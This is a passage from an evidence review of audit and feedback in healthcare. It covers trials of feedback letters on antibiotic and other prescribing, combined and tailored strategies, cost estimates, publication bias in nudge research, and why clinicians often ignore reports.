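In a large trial described by Ivers, Sales and colleagues, care improved more among recipients who saw how they compared with the top 10% of their peers than among those who saw the median. This direct comparison agrees with the meta-regression. In an Australian trial of feedback on antibiotic prescribing, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, the version with a peer comparison and a graph reduced prescribing the most, by 12%.

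The evidence for face-to-face delivery is harder to interpret. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in eight rural district hospitals in Kenya to improve the care of sick children. Staff at all eight received guidelines, training, feedback and aids such as dosing charts. In the control hospitals, the feedback was written and the training was by lecture. In the others, staff received feedback in person, along with supervision and a local facilitator who helped them solve problems. The table shows adherence after 18 months.

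| Practice | Written feedback | Face-to-face feedback, facilitation and supervision | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic (gentamicin) given once a day | 74.4% | 89.2% | 14.8 |
| Loading dose of quinine for malaria | 66.7% | 91.9% | 25.2 |
| Enough intravenous fluid for severe dehydration | 40.6% | 67.2% | 26.6 |

These are large differences between two programmes that both included feedback, but the trial can't show how much came from speaking to staff and how much from having a facilitator on site for 18 months. With only eight hospitals, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

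### Whether combining strategies helps

Health services often combine strategies, hoping that each will remove a different obstacle. In the current Cochrane review, feedback programmes with more co-interventions had larger effects, which supports combining other strategies with feedback. Ivers and Foy add that outreach visits in particular increased the effect of feedback. They expect adding visits to help most when clinicians lack knowledge that a visitor can supply.

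In *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions* (2014), Squires, Sullivan and colleagues examined 25 systematic reviews and found "no compelling evidence" that combined strategies work better than single ones.

Their strongest evidence came from three reviews with statistical tests. The largest, on ways of promoting guidelines, covered 208 studies with one to seven components and found no relationship between the number of components and the effect. A review on X-rays and other imaging for back and joint problems also found no relationship, but its estimate was imprecise. Each added component was associated with a loss of 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 11.6 to a gain of 6.6. The review therefore could not exclude a gain of 6 points per component, which would be a major benefit.

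In the third review, on computer reminders, reminders alone raised adherence by a median of 5.7 points compared with usual care, and adding them to other strategies raised it by 1.9 points compared with those strategies alone. The 1.9 points excludes whatever the other strategies achieved, so Squires and colleagues misread the review when they concluded that single interventions were more effective than combined ones. If the other strategies had raised adherence by 5 points, the combination would have raised it by about 7, more than the 5.7 points from reminders alone.

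The other comparisons counted how many studies had a positive result. Eight reviews compared combined and single strategies directly, and four of them favoured the combination. Another 23 compared each kind with a control group, and 15 of those found the two similar. Counting positive studies ignores the size of the effect. In the outreach review, for example, 26 of 28 studies of visits alone were positive, as were 40 of 45 studies of visits with other strategies. Squires and colleagues therefore rated both as "generally effective", and would have done so even if the combined programmes had achieved twice the improvement.

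In *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare*, Johnson and May (2015) examined 67 reviews and concluded that combining strategies was most likely to change behaviour. Their method could not establish this either, because they classed a review as covering "multiple interventions" even if its trials had tested various strategies separately, and they judged each review a success or failure by its authors' conclusions.

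*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what a second strategy adds. This meta-analysis covers 140 randomised trials that aimed to reduce low-value care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no benefit for patients. More than half of the trials concerned antibiotics. An odds ratio below 1 means less low-value care. The last column applies each odds ratio to a practice where 40% of patients receive the unnecessary treatment.

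| Strategy | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty | Fall from 40%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | Low | 3.6 |
| Audit and feedback | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | Low | 4.7 |
| Educating clinicians, plus audit and feedback | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | Moderate | 7.3 |
| Educating patients | 0.70 (0.30 to 1.66) | Low | 8.2 |

Education and feedback together achieved about as much as the sum of their separate effects. The odds ratio for the combination was 0.73, close to the 0.71 obtained by multiplying the separate odds ratios of 0.86 and 0.82. Other combinations, some of which included educating patients, had odds ratios between 0.57 and 0.64, but with low certainty. Raudasoja and colleagues conclude that a meaningful reduction may require several strategies.

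These comparisons are between different sets of trials, and the intervals for feedback alone and for the combination overlap. Even so, it seems more likely than not that a second strategy usually adds something, though not that it makes the first one work better. A service should therefore consider whether a few more points are worth the cost of each addition.

### Tailoring a programme to local barriers

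Programmes can tailor their strategies instead of adding more. Tailoring means finding out what stops clinicians in a particular place from following a recommendation, then choosing or designing a strategy to address it. For instance, if nurses know they should screen patients but don't have time, a tailored programme would change the appointment schedule rather than give them a lecture.

Cochrane's *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, updated in February 2026, covers 79 randomised trials, 52 of them new since the 2015 edition. In 23 trials with usable data, clinicians were more likely to follow recommended practice with a tailored strategy than with an untailored one (odds ratio 1.49, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.75). In 24 trials that compared a tailored strategy with no strategy, the odds ratio was 1.34 (1.17 to 1.53). From a baseline of 30%, these odds ratios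 would mean adherence rising to about 39% and 36% respectively.

The reviewers call the benefit over untailored strategies slight and rate the evidence as moderate certainty, because results varied widely between trials. When a trial reported several outcomes, they used the least favourable one. Using the most favourable outcomes instead raised the odds ratios to 1.74 and 1.51.

The two main results seem inconsistent. Tailored strategies should have a bigger advantage over no intervention than over an untailored strategy, unless the untailored strategy is useless or harmful. Yet their odds ratio was 1.34 against no intervention and 1.49 against untailored strategies. Dividing the first by the second gives untailored strategies an odds ratio of 0.90, which would make them slightly worse than doing nothing. That is hard to believe given the hundreds of trials in which ordinary feedback and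 reminders raised adherence. The confidence intervals overlap, so the discrepancy may be due to chance. The two sets of trials may also have dealt with different problems, or the tailored groups may have received more help overall than the untailored groups.

The first result is more relevant to a service that already plans to do something, and it is also the main comparison in the Cochrane review. An odds ratio of 1.49 for improving on an existing strategy would be large, since the odds ratio for feedback against no feedback is 1.47. The two results contradict each other, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect. Still, asking clinicians what stands in their way costs little compared with running a programme that addresses the wrong problem.

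### Testing new versions inside working programmes

In an implementation laboratory, researchers help a health service to improve its feedback through one trial after another:

1. The service keeps sending its current report to half of the clinicians, chosen at random, and sends a new version to the rest.
2. If adherence improves more with the new version, everyone gets it from then on. If not, the service drops it.
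3. The researchers then test another change against whichever version won.

Each step might add only a point or two, but Ivers and Foy expect the gains to accumulate. Every clinician gets some kind of feedback throughout, which also makes the trials easier to justify to the people who run the service.

One of the most thorough tests of this idea was disappointing. Stanworth, Walwyn and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Enhanced Performance Feedback on Appropriate Use of Blood Transfusions*, ran two trials inside a national audit in Britain's National Health Service. The audit team normally sent each hospital a report of about 50 pages, often a year or more after collecting the data. The researchers tested two improvements, separately and together:

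- **Better reports:** A summary of up to six pages showed how the hospital compared with others and recommended specific changes. A longer version and the usual report were also available.
- **More support:** Hospital transfusion teams got an online toolkit for sharing the results, setting goals and planning changes, and a phone call to explain how to use it.

The first trial covered transfusions around surgery, and the second covered transfusions for patients with blood cancers and related disorders. Each included about 135 hospital teams. The table shows the share of patients whose transfusions were all appropriate.

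| Trial and improvement | Standard version | Improved version | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: better reports | 18.4% | 17.6% | −1 (−7 to 4) |
| Surgery: more support | 18.1% | 18.0% | 1 (−5 to 6) |
| Blood disorders: better reports | 74.4% | 71.4% | −4 (−10 to 1) |
| Blood disorders: more support | 73.9% | 72.1% | −1 (−6 to 5) |

Neither improvement helped in either trial, even though the new reports included several features that meta-regressions had linked to larger effects, such as explicit goals and action plans. Practice in the surgical trial also had plenty of room to improve, although this was partly because the researchers defined an appropriate transfusion strictly.

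Poor engagement is one likely reason. About one in five hospital teams never downloaded their report, even though they had collected the data for it, so making the report shorter could not help them. The standard programme also already compared hospitals with one another and sometimes included templates for action plans, so the versions differed less than a good report differs from no report.

Another reason is that the trials were too small to detect a modest gain. Stanworth and colleagues calculated that they needed 152 hospital teams to detect an improvement of 6 points. Detecting an effect a third that size, 2 points, would take about nine times as many teams, or nearly 1,400, and they had only 189 hospital organisations to approach. Yet 2 points would be a good result for a redesigned report, since the median effect of feedback compared with no feedback is 2.7 points. A national laboratory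 made up of hospitals may therefore be unable to detect the small improvements it is supposed to accumulate.

Researchers can detect small differences more easily when they can randomise thousands of individual doctors. Schwartz and colleagues did this in Ontario, Canada, with letters to family doctors about their antibiotic prescribing for patients aged 65 and over. The letters reduced prescribing by 5% compared with no letter. The researchers also randomised the 4,041 doctors who got letters to different versions, to test two popular ideas about making feedback more persuasive.

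Doctors often dismiss feedback by saying that their patients are different. Half of the letters therefore adjusted the figures for the age, health and other characteristics of each doctor's patients, and stated on the first page that the comparison was fair. Doctors who received these letters prescribed slightly more than those who received unadjusted figures (rate ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.03). The interval is narrow enough to practically rule out any benefit from the adjustment, whereas the transfusion trials could not rule out a benefit from the changes they tested.

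The other idea was to emphasise the harms of antibiotics, because doctors tend to underestimate them. Half of the letters included a graphic about side effects and resistance, and the rest had one about how little unnecessary antibiotics help. Emphasising harms made no significant difference. A service can therefore leave out both changes, and leaving out adjustment saves a good deal of statistical work.

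New laboratories are still starting up. The Eastern Melbourne Primary Health Network (EMPHN), which supports general practices in part of Melbourne, Australia, set one up with Monash University and the data company Outcome Health. EMPHN's *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026) describes a pilot in late 2025 in which doctors at 21 practices received individual reports on preventing further strokes and screening for kidney disease. Of the 30 doctors who took part in the evaluation, 83% thought the reports would probably improve care, but only 37% gave reading them a high or moderate priority. The partners have not yet measured whether care improved.

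The pilot also gave reason to doubt that feedback should go only to individual doctors, although Cochrane's review links individual data to larger effects. Nurses and managers in these practices often did much of the improvement work, such as extracting the data and calling patients back. EMPHN suggests adding a report for the whole practice to the individual ones. The laboratory could test this by giving the added report to a random half of the practices.

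## Large trials run by health services

A health service that already holds prescribing records can send feedback to thousands of clinicians for little more than the price of postage. Seven of the eight trials in the table found that feedback reduced prescribing by 0% to 6% compared with no feedback, and the other found a reduction of about 11%. These are relative changes, not percentage points.

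| Place and date | Participants | Feedback | Drugs | Change relative to control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 2014 | 1,581 general practices | One letter | Antibiotics | −3.3% (−4.3 to −2.3) |
| Scotland, 2013 | 795 dental practices | Two or three graphs | Antibiotics | −5.7% (−10.2 to −1.1) |
| Ontario, published 2021 | 3,465 family doctors | One letter | Antibiotics | −4% (−8 to 0) |
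| Ontario, 2022 | 4,879 family doctors | One letter, repeated a month later | Antibiotics | −5% (−6 to −4) |
| Switzerland, 2013 | 2,900 doctors | Quarterly reports for two years | Antibiotics | Year 1: +0.8% (−2.6 to 4.3); year 2: −1.7% (−5.1 to 1.7) |
| Switzerland, 2018 | 3,426 doctors | Quarterly reports for two years | Antibiotics | Year 2: −0.1% (−1.2 to 1.0) |
| United States, 2014 | 1,525 prescribers | One letter | Opioids and stimulants | No reduction (a fall of more than 1.4% is unlikely) |
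| United States, 2015 | 5,055 prescribers | Three letters | Quetiapine | About −11% |

### Letters about antibiotics

In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to 3,227 general practitioners whose practices prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in their area. She told them this and suggested that they advise patients on self-care, offer prescriptions to use only if the illness persists, and discuss the problem with colleagues. In *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016) compared these practices with similar ones that got no letter. Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per 1,000 patients in the practices that got the letter and 131.3 in the others.

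The effect appeared in the first month and showed no sign of fading. The control practices also got the letter at the end of March 2015, and in April the gap between the groups shrank to about 1%, which is further evidence that the letter had caused the gap. The researchers also randomised whether the same practices received posters and leaflets for patients. These did not reduce prescribing, and in the month they arrived prescribing was 2.7% higher in the practices that received them.

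Every recipient got the same letter, so the trial can't show whether the comparison, the sender or the suggested actions made the difference. The Scottish trial is more informative about content. Elouafkaoui, Young and colleagues (2016), in *An Audit and Feedback Intervention for Reducing Antibiotic Prescribing*, randomised every eligible dental practice in the country. Dentists in the intervention group got a graph of their own monthly prescribing. For half of these practices, the researchers added a short text restating national guidance, which recommends local treatment, such as draining an abscess, before antibiotics.

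Dentists who got the text prescribed 6.1% less than those who got only the graph. Since half of the dentists got the text, the average reduction of 5.7% corresponds to roughly 2.6% for the graph alone and 8.7% for the graph with the text. Some graphs also had a line for all dentists in the area, which may have reduced prescribing by a further 4.3%, but the confidence interval just includes no effect. A third report during the year made no difference.

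Schwartz and colleagues tested the content of feedback in Ontario as well. In *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians* (2021), they sent doctors in the top quarter of prescribers a letter about either when to start an antibiotic or how long to continue it. The estimated reductions in prescriptions were similar, at 5% for the letter on duration and 4% for the letter on starting, and a direct comparison showed almost no difference (relative risk 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.02). *Educational Interventions to Reduce Prescription and Dispensing of Antibiotics in Primary Care*, a review of economic studies, reports the 5% reduction and no statistically significant effect from the letter on starting. The letter on duration was clearly better only at reducing courses longer than seven days.

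The second Ontario trial, in 2022, was not limited to high prescribers. According to *Spillover From an Intervention on Antibiotic Prescribing for Family Physicians* (2025), a later analysis of the trial, the letter compared the doctor's antibiotic prescribing with that of peers, gave the share of courses longer than seven days, and included advice on both starting and stopping antibiotics. The effect was again 5%, so feedback can work on ordinary prescribers too.

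### Two Swiss programmes that found no effect

Swiss doctors got far more feedback than English ones, with no clear benefit. In *Personalized Prescription Feedback Using Routinely Collected Data to Reduce Antibiotic Use*, Hemkens, Saccilotto and colleagues (2017) chose Switzerland's 2,900 primary care doctors with the highest antibiotic prescribing. Half got guidelines once and then a report every quarter for two years, by post and online.

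The confidence interval for the second year includes a reduction of up to 5.1%, so the programme could have worked as well as the English letter by then. Hemkens and colleagues also report in their supplementary results that 211 doctors declined the feedback. Without them, the estimated reduction in the second year was 3.4% (confidence interval from a 6.7% reduction to a 0.2% increase). That analysis is weaker evidence because doctors who refuse feedback probably differ from those who accept it, so excluding them undoes part of the randomisation.

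The near-absence of an effect in the second Swiss trial is much harder to explain away. The trial covered the top three quarters of prescribers, and its reports used claims from three insurers that served about half of the insured population. Doctors also got guidelines and information on antibiotic resistance in the community. In the second year, their prescribing was only 0.1% lower than in the control group, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction half as large as the one in England.

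*Adding to the mix*, a summary by the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA), lists the researchers' possible explanations: the data arrived late, the reports could not show whether a prescription suited the diagnosis, and flu-like illnesses increased during the trial. The last explanation is weak because an outbreak would have affected both groups. An accompanying editorial argued that feedback should be as simple as possible. The English letter was simpler, with one comparison and three suggestions, but the two countries differ in too many ways to be sure that simplicity was the reason.

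### Medicare's letters to heavy prescribers

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had one failure and one clear success. In 2014 it wrote to clinicians who prescribed far more opioids and stimulants than others in the same state and specialty. The letter showed the gap in words and graphs but did not threaten a penalty. Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016), in *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*, followed prescribing for 90 days and found a small, statistically insignificant increase.

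On average, these recipients accounted for about five times as many prescriptions as their peers, and investigators had already looked into 21% of them for fraud or abuse. Doctors who overprescribe for profit already know they are doing it, so a letter gives them no new information. Delivery was also poor. Of the 760 letters, 131 came back, and Medicare sent some of the replacements as late as November, two months after the first mailing.

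Sacarny and colleagues then tested a revised programme on quetiapine, an antipsychotic that doctors often prescribe for problems it has not been shown to help. They chose the 5,055 primary care prescribers who prescribed the most quetiapine, about 5% of all those who prescribed the drug. They sent half of them three letters saying that their prescribing was high compared with their peers' and that Medicare was reviewing it, and sent the control group an unrelated letter. Over nine months, the prescribers who were sent the three letters prescribed about 11% less quetiapine than the control group, and the difference lasted for two years.

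The two programmes differed in the drug, the number of letters, the mention of a review and the kind of prescriber, so the trials can't show which difference mattered. The prospect of a review is a plausible explanation for the different results, but it also makes the letters a mild form of enforcement, so a body without Medicare's powers may not achieve the same 11% effect.

### Three prompts tested side by side

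Letters arrive long before most of the decisions they are meant to change. American researchers tested whether prompts inside the record system would work better, in a trial called BEARI (Application of Behavioral Economics to Improve the Treatment of Acute Respiratory Infections). They wanted to reduce antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. In the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, they noted that most earlier programmes had assumed that doctors didn't know the guidelines. If doctors already knew them, more education would do little. The trial therefore tested three ways of influencing doctors who knew the guidelines:

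- **Suggested alternatives:** when a doctor entered one of these diagnoses, the screen offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Accountable justification:** a doctor who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the doctor typed nothing, the record showed that there was no justification.
- **Peer comparison:** a regular email told doctors whether they were among the "top performers", those with the fewest unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

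The researchers randomised each practice three times, once for each intervention. This produced eight groups, ranging from practices that received none of the interventions to those that received all three, and let the researchers use every practice to estimate each intervention's effect.

Meeker and colleagues published the results in 2016. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, reports that accountable justification lowered the antibiotic prescribing rate by 7.0 percentage points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Peer comparison lowered it by about 5 points, and suggested alternatives had no clear effect. The difference between 7 and 5 points is too small to conclude that justification works better than comparison.

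Prescribing also fell in the control practices, and this fall was larger than the extra reduction from any of the three interventions. An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, had a similar but more extreme result. All the clinicians first took a short course, and unnecessary antibiotic prescribing then fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits. None of the three interventions had a significant effect on this rate.

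The researchers followed the practices in the main trial for a year after the interventions ended. Practices that had used accountable justification no longer prescribed clearly fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the controls, but those that had received peer comparison still did, although their rate had begun to rise. Asking doctors for a reason probably works only while the prompt is on the screen, as with the paper reminders whose effect did not carry over. Comparison with peers may change what a doctor regards as normal, which would take longer to wear off. A service that wants to keep the larger effect of accountable justification would therefore probably need to leave the prompt on.

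### Why a 3% reduction can be worth a letter

An average practice would hardly notice the effect of the English letter, but the letter went to nearly 800 practices, and Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that it prevented 73,406 antibiotic items in six months. Printing and postage cost £4,335, or about £1.34 per doctor and 6p per item prevented. The public saved an estimated £92,356 on drugs, 21 times that amount, although the costs exclude the time of the staff who ran the programme.

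If every practice in the top fifth had received the letter, antibiotic use in England would have fallen by about 0.85%. The government was aiming for a 4% reduction in primary care, so the letter could have achieved about a fifth of that. The letter to the highest prescribers became an annual mailing, according to *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*, a report on a later trial.

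*Mailed Audit and Feedback for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Masucci, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed costing of the 2022 Ontario trial. The programme cost C$5.50 per doctor, of which C$3.62 was for preparing the data and managing the programme and C$1.88 for printing and posting. It lowered spending on antibiotics by C$55 per doctor over six months (95% confidence interval C$26 to C$84), and even the low end of that interval is almost five times the programme's cost.

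Masucci and colleagues' main result is a return of C$8.82 for every dollar spent, with an uncertainty interval from C$1.32 to C$22.56. This return appears to include the original dollar, because it matches their reported savings of C$43.03 per doctor only if those savings are what remains after paying for the programme. The net gain would then be C$7.82 per dollar, which is still very good.

A small percentage change in all antibiotic prescribing can also mean a larger percentage change in unnecessary prescribing. Masucci and colleagues put the unnecessary share at about a quarter. If the letters prevented only unnecessary prescriptions, a 5% reduction in the total would mean 20% fewer unnecessary ones. None of the letter trials could check this directly. In England, though, the reduction was confined to penicillins and macrolides, the types doctors usually prescribe for coughs and sore throats.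 Much of the unnecessary use is for these conditions.

Because letters cost little, a service also needs less evidence before trying them than before starting a programme of outreach visits, which has to work reasonably well to pay for itself. The service can send a letter to a random half of its doctors, see whether prescribing changes, and lose little if it doesn't. This holds only where prescribing data already exist. The Ontario and English figures leave out the cost of building a prescribing database, which could easily exceed all the other costs.

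### Why published averages can promise too much

The national antibiotic trials had smaller effects than the published average. In the feedback trials pooled by Xu and colleagues, total antibiotic volume fell by 11% on average, about twice the largest reduction in the six national trials in the table. National programmes may have smaller effects because they are usually simpler and cheaper. Publication bias may also have inflated the published average, since trials with positive results are more likely to be published.

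Publication bias distorts the evidence most when trials are small. Suppose an intervention's true effect is a gain of 2 percentage points, and many small trials test it, each with a standard error of 4 points. If journals accept only statistically significant gains, a trial must show a gain of at least 7.8 points to be published. About 7% of the trials would reach that threshold by chance, and their average gain would be 9.6 points, almost five times the true effect. If the trials were large enough to have a standard error of 0.5 points, nearly all the results would be significant and the published average would be very close to 2 points.

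Researchers can rarely measure this bias directly, because they don't know what is missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this problem for nudges by obtaining all the trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that design and test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

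DellaVigna and Linos then modelled what could explain the gap of 7.3 points. Publication bias in the journals, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of it, or roughly 5 points. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges, such as their subject and how they tried to influence people. Correcting the journal average only for publication bias would therefore give an expected effect of about 3.6 points, which is still more than twice what the governments got.

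*Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines two further reasons effects might shrink in large programmes: people's existing motivation, and substitution, where people do more of one desirable thing but less of another. Correcting the published record would not remove either problem.

### The dispute over the average nudge

Researchers also argued about publication bias in studies of a much larger set of nudges. In 2022, a meta-analysis in *PNAS* pooled 447 effects and found an average *d* of 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For comparison, Hallsworth and colleagues calculated a *d* of 0.19 for the English letter.

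Two teams reanalysed the data and published replies in the same journal. Szászi and colleagues used a selection model, which assumes that results on one side of a threshold, usually statistical significance, are more likely to be published. The model uses the pattern of results to estimate how many are missing, then gives more weight to the kinds that seem underrepresented. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a re-examination of the dispute, reports that this reduced the average to −0.01 (standard error 0.02).

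The other team, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), averaged the results of several models in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. Both corrected figures are close to zero, but they don't independently confirm each other. As Replication Index points out, one of the models in the second analysis was similar to the one Szászi and colleagues used, and both teams used the same data.

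Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to using an average, corrected or not, because the pooled studies covered such different interventions and behaviours that their mean doesn't describe any of them. Maier and colleagues agreed in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles that the variation was an important issue. An average near zero can come from some nudges that work well and many that do nothing.

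The objection is right for practical decisions. A hospital that wants to reduce antibiotic use needs the results of antibiotic letters, not an average that includes cafeteria menus. But publication bias can also distort the results for a single kind of nudge, so narrowing the question doesn't remove the problem. The nudge units' trials are better evidence than either correction, because DellaVigna and Linos had all of them and did not need to guess what was missing. Their average of 1.4 points is small but not zero, which suggests that "no evidence" is too pessimistic a summary for the kinds of nudge that governments use.

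The same method has since produced a similar result in research on climate change mitigation. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for publication bias in studies that tried to change behaviour without paying people, and found no remaining evidence that these interventions worked.

### How much to discount the clinical reviews

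The clinical trials show some of the same warning signs. For instance, small trials of reminders found larger gains than large ones, though publication bias may not be the only reason. The nudge-unit result is a mean, so the comparable figure for audit and feedback is the mean of 6.2 points, not the median of 2.7. That mean looks closer to the result from the academic journals than to the one from the nudge units.

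Still, a health service should not simply divide the clinical averages by six, the ratio of 8.7 to 1.4. About a quarter of the feedback results that Cochrane's reviewers collected show no gain, which suggests that journals did not reject most disappointing trials. Prominent journals also published several of the failures in this section. In addition, many nudges consist of a single letter or email, while feedback programmes combined a median of five techniques and often included training or visits.

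The discount should therefore depend on what the service plans to do. For a letter to every high prescriber, the national trials are the best guide, and they suggest a relative reduction of 3% to 5%, with a real chance of no effect. In the 2022 Ontario trial, a 5% reduction meant that 5.6% of patients got an antibiotic instead of 5.9%. For a more intensive programme, it is safer to plan with the median from the clinical reviews than the mean. No trial in this section tested outreach visits or opinion leaders on thousands of clinicians, so it is unknown how much of their effect is lost at national scale.

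## Process studies and theories: why many recipients do not change

A feedback report can change practice only if the clinician opens it, understands it, believes it, thinks the problem matters, decides to act and does so. With a pop-up, the clinician has to go through the same steps in a few seconds. Some recipients drop out at each step, so a strategy can work well on the people it reaches and still have a small average effect.

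### The chain from delivery to action

Suppose a health service emails a report to 1,000 doctors. The table uses invented but plausible percentages.

| Step | Share who get past it | Doctors left |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | 95% | 950 |
| The doctor opens the report | 60% | 570 |
| Understands it | 90% | 513 |
| Believes it | 75% | 385 |
| Thinks the problem important | 70% | 269 |
| Decides to change | 70% | 189 |
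| Changes | 60% | 113 |

At each step, at most 40% of the doctors who reach it drop out, yet only 113 of the 1,000 change what they do. If each of those 113 raises adherence by 30 percentage points, the average gain across all 1,000 is 0.113 × 30, or 3.4 points, which is close to the median of 2.7 points in Cochrane's current review of feedback.

Because the shares multiply, the service gains most by fixing the steps with the largest losses. If 90% of doctors opened the report instead of 60%, the average gain would rise to 5.1 points, whereas a perfectly clear report would raise it only to 3.8. Both figures assume that the extra doctors would respond like the others, which is optimistic for doctors who needed persuading to open the report.

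### How many recipients open a report or use a prompt

Actual losses at the start of the chain can be much larger than in the example. *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features* (McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of feedback to doctors in Ontario's nursing homes about drugs that increase the risk of falls. Doctors had to sign up for the report and then log in to a website to see it. Of 800 eligible doctors, 279 (35%) signed up. The researchers randomised 267 of these to four versions of the report, but only 27% to 31% of each group downloaded it, so about one in ten eligible doctors saw the figures.

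The trial compared two benchmarks (the top quarter of prescribers or the median) and two ways of presenting the data (patients at risk or patients safe from risk). Neither choice made a significant difference, but so few doctors read the report that the trial had little chance of detecting one. If a better version improved practice by 3 points among readers, and only 29% of doctors read it, the group average would improve by less than 1 point. Detecting that smaller effect would take about 12 times as many participants (1 / 0.29²) as if every doctor had read the report.

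Many doctors also don't open emails about their feedback or click through to it. Cancer Care Ontario emails family doctors every month when it updates their online reports, which list patients overdue for screening. According to *Testing Behavior Change Techniques to Encourage Primary Care Physicians*, half of the recipients don't open the email and fewer than 7% click the link. In *Designing Emails Aimed at Increasing Family Physicians’ Use of a Web-Based Audit*, between 2.4% and 4.1% of registered doctors went on to the report. In an Argentine trial, *Effect of a Social Norm Email Feedback Program on the Unnecessary Prescription*, 37% of heavy prescribers of the drug nimodipine opened the first email about their prescribing.

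An email's content can affect what recipients do after opening it. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*, an American trial, tested emails that encouraged clinicians to use a database of patients' prescriptions for controlled drugs. One version cited the legal duty to use the database and the other its clinical benefits. At least 62% of clinicians opened the legal version, and engagement with the clinical version was similar up to that point. But 35% clicked a link in the legal version, compared with 21% for the clinical version. The legal version also raised the share of clinicians with a database account by 17.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the clinical version. However, opening an account is a single task and much easier than changing how one prescribes.

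On-screen prompts reach clinicians without an email or a login, but clinicians ignore most of them. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) pooled 55 studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. Clinicians used the system in 34.2% of the cases where they could have (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). In studies that counted people instead of cases, 65.6% of clinicians used it at least once. Many clinicians therefore seem to try a system and then use it only occasionally. The true figures may be lower, because only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported use, and researchers have less reason to publish low figures.

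Kwan and colleagues found a mean gain of 5.8 points for decision support. If a prompt changes nothing when the clinician ignores it, that gain would correspond to about 17 points in the cases where clinicians used the system (5.8 / 0.342). This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of trials, and clinicians may use a system most when they already intend to follow its advice.

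### Why recipients reject the data

Ivers and Foy report that doctors who receive feedback commonly object that their patients are unusual, distrust the measurements, or see no way to improve. Much of the evidence on such reactions comes from *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)* (Brown, Gude and colleagues, 2019), which combined 65 papers based on interviews and observation. The papers covered 73 feedback programmes and 1,791 participants.

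Some of the objections were justified. One California doctor's feedback listed 32 of 91 patients with diabetes as having missing or poor test results. When the doctor checked the records, six entries on the first two pages were wrong. Another American doctor complained that the sample was "incredibly tiny" and perhaps untypical. A Danish doctor was frustrated at being unable to act on a quality problem because the report didn't name the patients concerned, and wasn't sure that the problem was real.

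Other objections may be a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Ivers and colleagues note that a doctor whose score is worse than expected can respond either by improving or by deciding that the data are invalid. Interviewers can't easily tell which objections are sincere, but a trial can test whether answering them helps. In Schwartz and colleagues' Ontario trial of antibiotic letters, adjusting the figures for patient mix did not reduce prescribing, so doubts about patient mix were probably not the main obstacle to change for those doctors.

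Doctors who accept the figures may still have other priorities. Danish doctors who received feedback on diabetes felt that high blood pressure and chronic lung disease needed more attention. By contrast, the Scottish family doctors interviewed about feedback on dangerous combinations of painkillers and other drugs all valued the work, and one said that practices "could be killing patients totally unnecessarily".

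Doctors who intend to improve often don't plan how to do it. In a Canadian study of feedback on chronic diseases, no participant reported using the figures to set specific goals. Doctors who saw a poor score usually resolved to try harder at each visit. They rarely set up a reminder or a system for calling patients back, so they had to rely on memory with every patient.

Feedback can also lead recipients to improve their scores without improving care. Brown and colleagues found that some professionals manipulated the data or changed which patients were counted. Others concentrated on the measured practice and neglected the rest of their work.

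Interviews can reveal what goes wrong but not how often. Brown and colleagues judged that 56 of the 65 papers had moderate or major limitations. People who never open a report are also easy to miss. McCleary and colleagues, for example, sent their follow-up questionnaire only to the minority of doctors who had downloaded the report.

### What makes an outreach visit persuade

Outreach visits lose far fewer people at the start. In the 1983 trial, 92% of the doctors who were offered a visit accepted. *A realist synthesis of educational outreach visiting and integrated academic detailing* (Luetsch, Wong and Rowett, 2023) examines what happens after a visit is accepted. A realist synthesis is a review of what works for whom, in what circumstances and why. This one drew on 43 documents, including 32 studies of visits about prescribing outside hospital wards.

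Doctors listen to outreach visitors whom they consider independent. They are more receptive when the visitor comes from an organisation they respect, and less so when they suspect that the real aim is to cut costs. Visitors gain credibility when they admit that the evidence is uncertain and when they follow up on questions they couldn't answer during the visit. Most visitors were pharmacists or doctors, which helped them understand the working conditions of the people they visited.

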